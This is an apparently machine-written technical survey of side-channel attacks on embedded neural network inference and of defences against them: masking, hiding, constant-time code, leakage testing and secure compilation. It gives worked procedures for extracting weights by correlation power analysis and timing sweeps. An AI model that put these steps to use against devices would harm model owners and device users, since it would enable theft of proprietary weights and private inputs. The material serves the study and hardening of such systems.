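# Hardware-software co-design for side-channel protected neural network inference

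## How power and timing reveal a network's weights, and how protection is measured

A side-channel attack recovers secret data from a computation's power use, electromagnetic emission or running time. Cryptographers first encountered these attacks in the 1990s, against encryption keys on smartcards. Neural networks are a newer target. A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from a long and often expensive training process. Running a trained network is called inference. Cameras, wearables, drones and cars now do this on their own chips, so anyone who has one of these products can also probe it.

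Protection against the probe can be built into the circuit, the program or the model. Hardware-software co-design splits that protection between the circuit and the program. Most published designs are for small networks on microcontrollers (the single-chip computers inside appliances and sensors) and FPGAs (reprogrammable chips).

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the products and a constant b, the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function f:

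output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A multiply-accumulate (MAC) operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. ReLU, the most widely used activation function, keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The last layer of a classifier usually ends by comparing the scores and picking the class with the highest one. The MAC operations leak information mainly through power consumption, while the activation functions and the final comparison leak it mainly through timing.

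### What is secret, and from whom

Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, divide the secrets into architecture, parameters and inputs. The architecture is the number, type and size of the layers. The parameters are the weights and biases, and a rival who copies them gets the trained model without needing the data or paying for training. Inputs count as secrets when the device handles medical or biometric data. Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021), in *Leaky Nets*, give the example of a fitness tracker that classifies heart signals. The model, which the maker wants to keep private, and the wearer's signals, which the wearer wants to keep private, both leak through the same power supply line.

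The attacker is usually assumed to have physical access to the device. *CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) assumes an attacker who feeds in inputs, sees the outputs and records the emissions without disturbing the computation, but cannot read the weights directly because of ordinary memory protection. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) assumes a similar attacker for small graphics processors, who knows the architecture and can open the case and place a probe wherever the chip leaks most. Its attack needs chosen inputs for 8-bit integer weights, to keep the number of guesses down, but only known inputs for 16-bit floating-point weights.

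In a profiled attack, a better equipped attacker loads weights they chose onto a second device of the same type and learns beforehand how each value looks in a trace, which is a recording of power or emission during one run. Defences against a probe do little to stop attackers who share a cloud server with their victim and watch its caches.

### Correlation power analysis on one weight

A chip draws current when its transistors switch. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025) gives the standard formula for this dynamic power, P = αCV²f, where C is the load capacitance, V the supply voltage, f the switching frequency and α the fraction of time the transistors spend switching. C, V and f hardly change from one run to the next, but α depends on the data, so the chip's power draw leaks information about that data.

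Attackers outside the factory cannot compute α for a whole chip, so they count bits instead. The Hamming weight of a number is how many ones its binary form contains, so 10110010 has a Hamming weight of 4. The Hamming distance between two numbers is how many bit positions differ, so the distance between 10110010 and 11011001 is 5. The better predictor of power depends on the hardware. On the microcontrollers that Batina and colleagues attacked, the data bus returns to all zeros before each instruction, so power follows the Hamming weight of the next value on the bus. Where a new value overwrites an old one in a register, power follows the Hamming distance between them.

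Correlation power analysis (CPA) uses these counts to recover a weight. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) describes the procedure for the first weight of the first hidden neuron. The attacker feeds random values into the input that this weight multiplies, keeps all other inputs fixed, and records a trace for each value. The attacker then finds the part of the trace where the multiplication happens, lists the candidate weights, and predicts the leakage each candidate would produce for each input. Finally, the attacker selects the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the recorded traces.

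Suppose the weight is an 8-bit integer with a true value of 3, so there are 256 possible candidates. Here are the predictions for two candidates over four inputs, beside invented power readings in arbitrary units.

| Input | Product and ones if the weight is 3 | Product and ones if the weight is 5 | Power reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 111, six ones | 185, five ones | 6.5 |
| 85 | 255, eight ones | 425, five ones | 7.4 |
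| 11 | 33, two ones | 55, five ones | 2.9 |
| 64 | 192, two ones | 320, two ones | 1.6 |

The Pearson correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. It is 0.97 between the readings and the predictions for 3, and 0.72 for 5. With four readings that gap could be luck, but over thousands of traces it would not be. An attack usually needs thousands because a real reading also reflects everything else the chip is doing at that moment. When Batina and colleagues attacked 8-bit weights on an Arm Cortex-M3 microcontroller, they first targeted the product stored as a wide integer. The correct weight reached a correlation of only about 0.1 and stood out after about 50,000 traces. Where the program then cut the result down to 8 bits, the same attack on the shorter value reached about 0.34 and needed about 10,000 traces.

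In the example, the product alone cannot separate the candidates 3, 6 and 12. Doubling a weight shifts the product left by one binary place without changing its number of ones, so all three candidates give identical predictions. The running sum can separate them, because adding an earlier non-zero value to the product breaks this pattern. This may partly explain why Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, found correlation unreliable for the first weight of each convolution kernel (a small grid of weights that slides across an image) and recommend attacking the first two weights together through their partial sums.

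After recovering one weight, the attacker repeats the procedure for the next. Once the attacker knows a whole layer, they can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs to the next layer. The effort therefore grows in proportion to the number of weights, not exponentially as it would if the attacker guessed them all at once, and one set of traces can be reused for many weights. Floating-point weights add candidates to test, about 4.3 billion for a 32-bit number, but an approximate value is enough. Unlike an encryption key, which is useless with one wrong bit, a network with slightly wrong weights still classifies almost as well. In one case, Batina and colleagues recovered 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89.

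### Leakage through time

Timing attacks can work without most of this statistical analysis. A program's running time can reveal secret data when the data determine which instructions run, or when an operation takes longer for some operands than for others. Maji and colleagues found both kinds of leak on three small processors: an 8-bit ATmega328P, an Arm Cortex-M0+ and a custom RISC-V chip.

Programmers commonly write ReLU as a branch, which on these processors takes a different number of cycles for positive and negative sums. The timing reveals only the sign of the sum, but an attacker who chooses the inputs can use it to work out the weights. The attacker sets every input except one to zero, so that the sum is wx + b, and raises x step by step from 0. The timing flips where the sum changes sign. In the fixed-point example of Maji and colleagues, with 4-bit weights, five of the weights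 produced flips at 108, 36, 18, 16 and 14. Only a bias of size 108 fits all five, and the timing with all inputs at zero showed that it was positive. The weights follow by division, so a flip at 36 means −3 and a flip at 18 means −6. Weights with the same sign as the bias never bring the sum to zero. To find those, the attackers fed 200 into an input whose weight they already knew to be −1, which moved the starting sum from 108 to −92, and repeated the sweep.

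Multiplication leaks too if the processor has no floating-point hardware and multiplies floating-point numbers in software. On the ATmega328P, the time this takes depends on the mantissas, the fractional parts of the two operands. Maji and colleagues timed 128 input mantissas against 128 weight mantissas and found that each weight mantissa had its own pattern of durations, so an attacker can identify it by looking up the pattern in a table. In a binarized network, whose weights are only +1 and −1, negating an input for −1 takes extra cycles, which reveals the weight directly. Some programs save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and the resulting timing differences reveal which input pixels are blank, which is enough to redraw a handwritten digit. On a two-layer digit recogniser, the timing attacks recovered fixed-point and binary parameters exactly and floating-point ones to within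 1%.

Timing also reveals which activation function a network uses. In measurements by Batina and colleagues, ReLU took about 6 microseconds, tanh between 52 and 211, sigmoid between 152 and 222, and softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, between 724 and 877. Better hardware closes some of these leaks without extra work for the programmer. On the Cortex-M0+, software division takes longer the more 1 bits there are in the result, whereas the RISC-V chip has a hardware divider that always takes 32 cycles.

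### Attacks on unprotected devices

Extraction of weights by correlation began with *CSI NN* in 2019. Batina and colleagues held an electromagnetic probe over microcontrollers with opened packages and reconstructed several networks, including a digit recogniser with four hidden layers of 200 neurons. The original classified 98.16% of test images correctly and the copy 98.15%. Later work on microcontrollers has mostly refined this result. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of one floating-point weight on a Cortex-M4, with a success rate of 99% at 171 traces and 100% from 263 onward. The attack first required 50,000 profiling traces from the same physical board, so the experiment did not test how well a profile would transfer to another device. The target was also the network's first weight, which is the easiest to recover because it is multiplied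 by an input the attacker chooses.

Hardware that processes many values at once should be harder to attack, because the other computations act as noise. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) cites an attack on an FPGA with a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass data to their neighbours. The attack used several rounds of correlation power analysis (CPA) in sequence to reduce this noise, and it extracted weights that the array processed in parallel.

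The *BarraCUDA* attack of Horvath and colleagues recovered weights and biases from the commercial graphics processors on two small Nvidia boards for edge devices, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. Collecting traces took ten days on the first and one day on the second, and aligning them took another day or two. The attack then recovered one 8-bit weight every five minutes. At that rate, one machine would need nine and a half years to recover a million weights, although the work can easily be split among many machines. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advises customers to prevent physical access, but this does little to protect a company that sells the device to the attacker.

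*Kraken* extends the attack to Tensor Cores, the matrix-multiplication units on which most current networks run. The earlier attack modelled a single thread of the graphics processor. Horvath and colleagues instead added up the predicted power of parallel threads that use the same weight on different inputs, and set some inputs to zero to isolate one weight at a time. They extracted all 288 first-layer weights of a two-layer network from an Orin Nano with a few hundred thousand traces, whereas *BarraCUDA* had needed millions. They also used an antenna to record emissions from a desktop RTX 4090 running a language model with a billion parameters. T-tests on 300,000 traces detected a dependence on a single weight, which is a much weaker result than recovering its value. The card's emissions were still detectable from a metre away through glass.

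Published attacks on Google's Edge TPU, a fixed-function accelerator for neural networks, have recovered architecture and inputs. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) removed the fan and heat sink from a Coral development board, found the spot on the chip that leaked the most, and identified the configuration of every layer, one at a time, with 99.91% accuracy on models as large as ResNet-50. NC State, their university, reports that they disclosed the weakness to Google. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed the images that such a chip was processing. Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2 has resisted electromagnetic probing somewhat better. The only electromagnetic attack on its weights in Kurian and colleagues' survey of earlier work recovered just a few, from a binarized network. The survey also lists a cold boot attack that recovered weights, but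 that attack reads data left in memory after a restart rather than the chip's emissions.

### Masking, hiding and constant-time code

CPA depends on predicting a value inside the chip. Masking makes the prediction impossible by splitting each value into random shares and computing on the shares. In arithmetic masking, the shares add up to the value modulo a fixed number. With modulus 256, numbers wrap round to 0 after 255. Suppose the device must multiply a pixel of 37 by a weight of 3. It draws a random number, 200, and subtracts it from 37, which gives 93 after wrapping. The shares, 200 and 93, add to 293, which wraps to 37. The device multiplies each share by 3, giving 600, which wraps to 88, and 279, which wraps to 23. The results add to 111, which is 3 × 37.

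On each run, the device draws a new random number, so the shares change even for the same pixel. An attacker who knows the pixel and correctly guesses the weight would predict the six ones in the binary form of 111, but the chip never holds 111 while the shares are kept separate. Each share alone is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, whatever the pixel was. The design is then secure to first order, meaning against attacks that use one point of leakage at a time. A second-order attack combines two points, for instance by multiplying the readings taken when the chip handled each share. It generally needs many more traces because the product contains the noise of both readings. A third share would make a third-order attack necessary, but would add overhead to the design.

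Only the pixel was split in this example. The device still loaded the weight from memory unmasked, and an attacker who has profiled the device might learn something from that, so Batina and colleagues suggest masking weights as well as inputs. They use Boolean masking, in which the shares recombine by exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that outputs 1 wherever two bits differ. With the pixel 37 and the random number 200, the second share is 237.

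Arithmetic masking suits MAC operations because each share can be multiplied by a known constant separately. ReLU is harder to mask because the sign of a sum depends on both shares together, and neither share alone reveals it. For such steps, designers use gadgets, which are small masked circuits or routines proved secure in isolation. These gadgets account for much of the overhead of masking. In hardware, glitches, which are momentary false values on a wire, can also mix shares that the design is meant to keep separate.

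Hiding leaves values unmasked but makes their leakage harder to exploit by adding noise, balancing circuits or inserting random delays. Shuffling is the most common form of hiding in work on neural networks. The products inside a neuron can be added in any order, so the device picks a new random order for each run, and the timing of the multiplication that the attacker targets varies between traces. Every trace still contains leakage from the unmasked product, so hiding raises the number of traces an attack needs, but there is no proof that it puts that number out of an attacker's reach.

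The running time of constant-time code does not depend on the data, which defeats the ReLU sweep and the multiplication tables described above. The power trace remains as informative as before, and Maji and colleagues warn that a device with timing countermeasures may still be vulnerable to statistical attacks that use its power consumption. A complete defence has to address both timing and power leakage.

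### Testing for leakage

Trying every possible attack on a protected device is impractical, so evaluators usually begin with a statistical test for any dependence on the data at all. The common one, test vector leakage assessment (TVLA), comes from cryptography, where the standard ISO/IEC 17825 builds on it. The evaluator records one set of traces with a fixed input and another with random inputs, interleaved so that slow drift in the equipment affects both alike. At every time sample Welch's t-test then compares the averages of the two sets:

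t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the mean readings, s₁² and s₂² their variances, and n the number of traces in each set. A score above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as detected leakage. *Beyond TVLA* (Mikulec, Breier and Hou, 2026) gives the probability of a false alarm at this threshold as 6.8 in a million. That figure applies to a single time sample. The paper's analysis covered 108,300 samples of each trace, which would produce about 0.7 false alarms on average if the samples were independent. An isolated crossing in a long trace is therefore weaker evidence of leakage than a score that keeps growing as more traces are collected.

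The score for a real leak grows with the square root of the trace count. If the two means differ by 0.02 and both standard deviations are 1, which is a very faint leak, the formula reduces to 0.02 × √(n/2). The same chip then scores 2.2 with 25,000 traces per set, which passes easily, about 4.5 with 100,000, which is right at the threshold, and 6.3 with 200,000, which fails. A claim that a design "passes TVLA" therefore means little without the number of traces, and scores from designs tested at different counts are not comparable.

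A pass also applies only to the device, board, probe position and channel that the evaluator tested. *Side-Channel Leakage Assessment of an FPGA-Based AES-256 Implementation Using TVLA* (Waszkiewicz, 2026) tested an encryption circuit with 20,000 traces per configuration and found 84 leaking points in its power use but only 10 in its electromagnetic emission.

The t-test compares averages, so in its usual form it detects only first-order leakage. A masked design can pass it and still be broken by a second-order attack, unless the evaluator also combines samples before testing. The t-test can also miss leakage in designs that use hiding, such as shuffling. Mikulec and colleagues tested a shuffled neuron with 784 inputs on a Cortex-M4, and in one fixed-versus-random setting the t-score stayed below the 4.5 threshold throughout, at 25,000 traces per set. The Anderson–Darling test, which compares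 whole distributions, crossed its own threshold at three samples. So few crossings could be false alarms, but a CPA on the product of the readings at the test's two strongest peaks, using up to 50,000 traces, recovered the exponent byte of the target weight, 8 of its 32 bits. One of the two peaks was at the end of the computation, when the sum is complete regardless of the order in which the products were added, which may be why shuffling did not conceal it.

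Failing TVLA does not prove that an attacker can recover the weights. Horvath and colleagues point out that the test responds to any leakage, exploitable or not, so when attacking, they use it to find the best place for the probe before starting the slower extraction. The most convincing evaluations report a t-test, with its trace count, and an actual attack, run against the design with its protection on and off.

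### Counting the cost

Area on an FPGA is counted in look-up tables (LUTs), which are small configurable blocks of logic, and flip-flops, which each store one bit. On a custom chip, the equivalent is silicon area. Time is counted in clock cycles per inference. Converting cycles to seconds requires the clock frequency, so the cycle count alone understates the slowdown when protection forces a slower clock. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a design that draws one and a half times the power for twice as long uses three times the energy. For battery-powered devices, energy is often the deciding measure.

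Unlike an ordinary circuit, a masked one needs a supply of random bits. Splitting the 784 pixels of a small digit image into two 8-bit shares each takes 6,272 fresh random bits per inference, before counting any that the gadgets need. Batina and colleagues note that true random number generators add substantial area and performance overhead, and a published area figure may or may not include one. Memory use also grows, since two shares occupy twice the space of one value. Accuracy must be measured too if the designer shrinks the weights to fewer bits or retrains the model to reduce the overhead of protection. Any overhead ratio also depends on its baseline. A masked circuit that takes twice the cycles of a slow unprotected one may still be slower than a good processor running unprotected code.

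Co-design is an attempt to reduce this overhead by implementing each part of the protection in hardware or software, whichever adds less. Hardware can supply random numbers, run gadgets quickly and keep shares on separate wires. Software can set the order of operations, handle many different networks and be updated after the chip has shipped. Software controls the hardware through the instruction set, so designers often add an instruction-set extension, a group of new instructions for controlling the added hardware.

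A masked program that is correct on paper can still leak its secret when it runs. For example, the Boolean shares of the pixel 37 were 200 and 237, and the program may load 200 into a register and later overwrite it with 237. The bits that flip are those in which the shares differ, which are the 1 bits of their XOR, 37. The power drawn at that instant therefore follows the Hamming weight of the secret pixel, on every run and for every choice of random number. To prevent this, a programmer needs to know which registers the processor reuses, and a hardware designer needs to know which values are shares of each other.

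## Masking in software on a microcontroller

Masking in software needs no new hardware. The device maker replaces the inference program with one that computes on shares. Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues wrote what they believe is the first such program for networks with ordinary multi-bit weights, described in *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (2022). Earlier masked designs were circuits for binarized networks. Their program, a C library, splits each weight and input into two shares. They assume an attacker who owns the device, chooses its inputs, sees its outputs and measures its power use, but does not open the chip or disturb the computation.

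Arithmetic masking works on integers that wrap around, so the library stores each value as a 32-bit integer instead of a floating-point number. The last 6 bits hold the fraction, so 1.5 becomes 96. The modulus for the shares is 2³².

### Gadgets for sums, activations and maxima

Most of the work is in the weighted sums. If an input x splits into x₀ + x₁ and a weight w into w₀ + w₁, their product has four parts:

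xw = x₀w₀ + x₁w₁ + x₀w₁ + x₁w₀

The gadget keeps two running sums. One starts at a random number r and accumulates x₀w₀ and x₁w₁, while the other starts at −r and accumulates x₀w₁ and x₁w₀. They add up to the full weighted sum because r cancels. Each running sum mixes both shares of the input, so without r it could reveal something about the input. A single r is enough for a whole neuron, provided the program adds it before the first product.

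Multiplying two numbers with 6 fractional bits gives a result with 12, so the program has to drop 6 of them. It does this once per neuron, on each share separately. The result is usually exact or off by one in the last place, but occasionally it is badly wrong. For example, dropping two bits from the earlier pixel value of 37, with modulus 256, should give 9. The gadget divides the first share by 4. It subtracts the second share from 256, divides the difference by 4, and subtracts the result from 256. Both divisions round down. Shares of 200 and 93 become 50 and 216, which add up to 10 after wrapping. But shares of 20 and 17, which add up to 37 without wrapping, become 5 and 197, which add up to 202.

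Such failures are rare only if the values are small compared with the modulus. Athanasiou and colleagues keep values within about 2¹⁶ of zero, so at most about one in 33,000 truncations fails, according to the formula they cite. A network with 522 neurons truncates 522 times per image, so up to 1.6% of images could be affected, although an error in one neuron does not necessarily change the label.

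ReLU needs the sign of the sum, which is the top bit of a signed integer. The top bits of two arithmetic shares do not determine it, because a carry from the lower bits may change the result. The gadget therefore converts the sum to Boolean shares, in a loop that runs 31 times for a 32-bit number, and takes the top bit of each share. The XOR of those two bits is the sign, but the program never computes it. The program flips one of the bits so that their XOR is 1 for a positive sum and 0 for a negative one. It then converts the pair back to arithmetic shares and multiplies it by the sum, which produces shares of the sum if it is positive and shares of zero otherwise.

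Comparing two values works the same way, since a is larger than b if a − b is positive. Convolutional networks use this comparison for max pooling, which keeps only the largest of a few neighbouring values. The gadget computes sa + (1 − s)b, where s is a shared bit that equals 1 if a is larger.

The library has no gadget for argmax, which picks the class with the highest score. It returns the scores in shares, and the device has to add the shares together to find the highest. In this threat model the attacker sees the scores anyway. But in a product that displays only a label, adding the shares would put unmasked scores on the chip. An attacker could use them for CPA because each score is a weighted sum of the last layer's weights.

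### Composing gadgets and reusing random numbers

Gadgets that are secure on their own can leak when one feeds another. Suppose a program adds x and y share by share, so that z₀ = x₀ + y₀ and z₁ = x₁ + y₁. Neither sum mixes two shares of the same number. But a later gadget that takes both z and x as inputs may combine z₀ with x₁. Since z₀ contains x₀, the result involves both shares of x, and the security proof no longer rules out a leak. Adding a fresh random number to one share of z and subtracting it from the other restores the guarantee.

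The stronger property, strong non-interference, requires that with two shares, each output share can be simulated using only random numbers, and each internal value using at most one share of each input. Athanasiou and colleagues prove this for all their gadgets, so any network built from them is secure to first order, however many layers it has, as long as each intermediate value leaks separately from the others.

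Masking a neural network requires many random numbers. If every weight gets its own mask, a layer with n inputs and m neurons needs mn + 9m of them per inference, which is 406,016 for 784 inputs and 512 neurons. This is rarely a problem for ciphers, which have only a short key to mask. Because neurons in the same layer do not use each other's results, Athanasiou and colleagues reuse the same random numbers for every neuron in a layer and give all its weights one common mask. Each layer then needs only nine random numbers, whatever its size, and they prove that this preserves first-order security. The method fails within a max-pooling gadget, because each comparison uses the result of the previous one and the masks would cancel.

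### Leakage tests and slowdown

The leakage test used a tiny network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, on an Arm Cortex-M4 running at 168 MHz. With constants in place of the random numbers, the t-scores far exceeded the threshold of 4.5 at 100,000 traces. With real random numbers, they stayed within the threshold at a million traces, whether or not the neurons shared the same random numbers. A second-order test at a million traces did detect leakage, as expected with two shares, and this result also shows that the equipment could pick up faint signals. A PC generated the shares and the random numbers and sent them to the board, so the test does not cover leakage from a random number generator or from the initial splitting of the weights.

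Athanasiou and colleagues compared the speed of masked and unmasked versions of their own code, including the time a software generator took to produce the random numbers.

| Network | Processor | Slowdown with separate masks | Slowdown with reused masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 hidden neurons | Cortex-M4 | 29.8 | 5.6 |
| 15 hidden neurons | Intel desktop | 33.5 | 5.6 |
| 512 hidden neurons, binary weights | Intel desktop | 31.6 | 5.4 |
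| Convolutional, 6 and 16 channels | Intel desktop | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| Convolutional, 16 and 32 channels | Intel desktop | 4.0 | 2.3 |

The paper's summary figure, a slowdown of about 2 to 5 times, applies only when masks are reused. Without reuse, generating random numbers takes most of the time. The rest of the slowdown is close to what we would expect from the arithmetic, since multiplying two shared numbers takes four ordinary multiplications. Convolutional networks slow down less, and the authors suggest this is because they access memory in a more orderly way.

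Only one of these networks ran on a microcontroller, and limited memory restricted it to 250 inputs. The library stores two 32-bit shares for every weight, so a network with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and 10 outputs would need about 3.3 megabytes, but the chip has only one megabyte of flash. Accuracy on handwritten digits changed by −0.33 to +0.19 percentage points, so the rare truncation failures had little effect.

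The binarized network in the table also had a slow baseline, because the library treats +1 and −1 as ordinary 32-bit weights. A program written for binary weights can pack many of them into one register and process them with a single logic instruction. The slowdown from masking would probably be much larger if measured against unprotected code written that way.

### Finding the sign with lookup tables

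*ARMOR* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents masked software designed for binarized networks, whose activation function outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. Argmax also depends on signs, because a program can find the highest score by subtracting one score from another and checking the sign of the result. A fast masked way to extract a sign bit therefore speeds up both steps and supplies the argmax gadget that the earlier library lacks.

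Kim, Shin and Jung (2026), who also co-wrote the paper, describe the method for activations in a patent application, *Method and System for Side Channel Countermeasure for Activation Function*. The method adds the two arithmetic shares two bits at a time, as a person adds long numbers digit by digit, but looks up each step in a table. Only the carries matter until the top two bits, where the table returns the sign. For the pixel 37, the steps are as follows.

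| Bits | From 200 | From 93 | Carry in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest two | 00 | 01 | none | carry 0 |
| Next two | 10 | 11 | 0 | carry 1 |
| Next two | 00 | 01 | 1 | carry 0 |
| Top two | 11 | 01 | 0 | sign 0, so not negative |

A carry depends on both shares, so the program must keep it masked. Each table returns the carry XORed with a random bit, and the next table is built to accept it in that form. The program also XORs the two bits from one share with another random number before the lookup, because the table index would otherwise combine raw bits of both shares. The tables are small, with 16 possible inputs for two bits from each share, or 32 with a masked carry. The last table returns a masked sign bit, which the program converts to arithmetic shares and maps to +1 or −1 for the next layer. Masked circuits for binarized networks solve the same carry problem with masked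 adders.

Shin and colleagues report a 42% performance improvement over the software of Athanasiou and colleagues. The code published with *ARMOR* measures the mean number of clock cycles per inference on a desktop-class x86 processor, using a binarized network with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. A microcontroller has different memory and instruction timings, so the gain there could be larger or smaller.

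Faster sign extraction is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The ReLU gadget accounts for less than 3% of the arithmetic operations in a masked neuron with 784 inputs, by Athanasiou and colleagues' count. That count leaves out memory access and random number generation, but the weighted sums still account for most of the work. Simpler handling of binary weights probably contributed too.

Shin and colleagues also removed gadgets from earlier work that they found were flawed and reduced accuracy. The most likely candidate is truncation, the only gadget in the earlier library that is inexact by design. A binarized network does not need it, because multiplying by +1 or −1 adds no fractional bits. In the *ARMOR* code's accuracy test on 10,000 digit images, neither layer shows any loss from masking. The network mislabels 1,097 of the images because of errors in the model itself.

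### Why proven code leaks on a real processor

The proofs assume that an attacker with one probe observes one value. That assumption fails when two shares pass through the same register or bus in succession, as with the pixel's Boolean shares 200 and 237, whose XOR is the secret value 37. Arithmetic shares are less exposed but not immune. The XOR of the arithmetic shares 200 and 93 is not 37, but for any pair of arithmetic shares, the lowest bit of the XOR equals the lowest bit of the secret, because no carry reaches that position.

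Reusing masks creates a related risk. If one masked weight overwrites another with the same mask, the number of flipped bits depends on the difference between the weights, and is zero if they are equal. A t-test that varies only the network's inputs cannot detect this, since the weights are the same in both sets of traces. Athanasiou and colleagues treat leakage from such transitions as a separate problem. Their million-trace test covers only one compiled program on one chip, and a different compiler could produce a program that leaks.

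Cryptographers have seen many such failures. In *Provable Secure Software Masking in the Real-World*, Beckers, Wouters and colleagues (2022) examined open-source masked implementations of the AES cipher and recovered keys with a first-order attack, which masking should have prevented. Some of the faults were ordinary mistakes, such as software bugs and misconfigured random number generators. Gerard and Guerreau masked the encryption scheme FrodoKEM in plain C, but they describe that version as "naturally subject to leakage" and rewrote the basic gadgets by hand in Cortex-M4 assembly.

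Even carefully written assembly code can leak through storage that is not visible in the instruction set. In *PoMMES*, Zeitschner and Moradi describe a program that loads one share from memory and later loads the other into a different register. They inserted a harmless store between the two loads, expecting it to clear any value retained in the memory path, but a t-test still showed a clear leak at the second load. The leak disappeared when they replaced the store with a harmless load. The chip behaves as if it had a hidden register that keeps the last loaded value until the next load.

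An optimising compiler may load two one-byte shares that are adjacent in memory with a single instruction. This is faster and gives the correct result, but it puts both shares in one register. The processor's logic for selecting registers and forwarding recent results can also briefly mix values from several registers.

### Compilers that keep shares apart

One remedy is to repair the program after compilation. *Rosita* (2019), a tool by Shelton and colleagues, simulates the leakage of a compiled program and inserts instructions that overwrite leftover sensitive data with random values. On the ChaCha cipher, it removed more than 99% of the leakage and made the program 64% slower. The result depends on how well the simulation matches the chip.

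*PoMMES*, presented in 2024, instead works during compilation, when the compiler assigns variables to registers. The programmer supplies masked C code and marks the secret inputs. The compiler then avoids overwriting one sensitive value directly with another, moves sensitive values to memory so that they are not in registers together, and inserts dummy loads and stores between sensitive values that would otherwise follow each other along the memory path. Since manufacturers rarely publish their processors' internal designs, its rules are designed for a worst-case chip that has every known kind of leak. The extra memory traffic made programs 1.3 to 3.5 times slower than the output of the standard GCC compiler with optimisation turned off.

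Zeitschner and Moradi (2026), in *CoMEMS*, removed essentially all of that slowdown under the same worst-case assumptions. They checked six masked programs by simulation and by measuring power on Cortex-M0 and Cortex-M3 processors. The baseline is still unoptimised GCC code, so a product that now ships optimised code would probably slow down. The compiler only preserves the security of the C code it receives, so it cannot repair a faulty masking scheme. Work on the compiler for Jasmin, a language for cryptographic code, is at an earlier stage. *Toward Secure Compilation* (Schmitt, Wroblewski and colleagues, 2026) added a check that reports where shares come into contact but does not yet separate them.

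These methods depend on the processor executing instructions in the order the compiler chose. Small microcontrollers do this, but many larger processors reorder instructions and assign physical registers themselves. Desmet, Kundu and Verbauwhede (2026), in *Masking Out of Order*, measured the power use of such processors and found that this assignment can make one share overwrite another even when the program keeps them in separate registers. The processor also decides at run time which instructions run side by side, and so leak together. The researchers used these effects to break a masked post-quantum encryption program that was secure in theory. The leakage also changed with the clock frequency, so a program that passed a leakage test at one speed might fail at another. They recommend running cryptographic software only at frequencies where it has passed a test, and moving part of the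 protection into the hardware.

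## Masked accelerators for binarized networks

In a custom circuit, the designer decides which values pass through which register, and so can prevent one share from accidentally overwriting another. Dubey, Aysu and colleagues at North Carolina State University built three masked accelerators between 2020 and 2022, with each new design meant to fix a weakness in the previous one. All three run binarized networks on an FPGA and classify 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits.

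Binarized networks need no multipliers. The hardware stores +1 as the bit 1 and −1 as the bit 0, and multiplies two such values with an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs are equal. A neuron with n inputs counts the ones, doubles the count and subtracts n. In the first layer, which receives 8-bit pixels, each weight selects either the pixel or its negative. The designer still has to mask addition, the sign function after each sum, and the final search for the highest score.

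The designs protect only the weights. The attacker owns the device, knows the circuit, chooses the images and records the power use. The weights enter the circuit unmasked, so the designs offer no assurance against an attacker who first profiles an identical device.

### MaskedNet and the sign of a share

In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020) first attacked their own unprotected circuit, which has three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. An adder tree sums each neuron's products pairwise over ten stages, with registers after each stage. A second-stage register holds the sum of four pixels, each with its sign set by one weight. The attacker therefore has only 16 combinations of weights to test, and CPA narrows these to the correct one and its exact negative.

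To mask the adder tree, the circuit splits each pixel a into two shares, a random number r and the difference a − r. It sends the two sets of shares through the same tree one after the other, and the two totals add up to the true sum.

The flaw is that the subtraction has no modulus. In the earlier example with modulus 256, the second share of a pixel was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255. Here the second share, a − r, can be negative, and how often that happens depends on the pixel a. If r is uniform between 0 and 255, the share is negative in 85% of runs for a pixel of 37 and in 21% for a pixel of 200. The attacker already knows the pixel, but the weight decides whether the circuit adds the share or its negative. For the pixel of 37, a weight of −1 reduces the chance of a negative value from 85% to 14%, so the average state of the sign bit reveals the weight.

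Dubey and colleagues used hiding to protect this one bit, the sign bit. They built its logic in a style that computes every value together with its opposite and resets both wires to 0 before each step, so exactly one wire rises each time. Power use stays constant only if the two wires have the same electrical load, which is hard to achieve in a real layout. A comparison of average power still distinguished the bit's two values after 40,000 traces.

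As in masked software, the activation function has to find the sign of the sum, which is its top bit, without adding the two share totals. The XOR of the totals' top bits is correct only when the lower bits produce no carry. For example, modulo 256, 200 and 167 both have a top bit of 1, so the XOR is 0, which matches the top bit of their sum, 111. For 200 and 100, the XOR is 1, but the lower seven bits carry into the top position, so the sum, 44, has a top bit of 0. The circuit therefore has to compute the carry and keep it masked.

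MaskedNet computes each sign with a chain of 19 look-up tables. The tables pass along a masked carry, much as the software tables do, but each handles one bit position instead of two. One sign takes 19 cycles, but the chain works on 19 neurons at once and finishes one per cycle.

The same chain finds the highest score. To compare a class with score a₁ + a₂ to one with score b₁ + b₂, the circuit computes a₁ − b₂ and a₂ − b₁. Neither difference combines two shares of the same score. The first class has the higher score if the differences add up to a positive number, so the chain again computes the sign of a sum of two shares.

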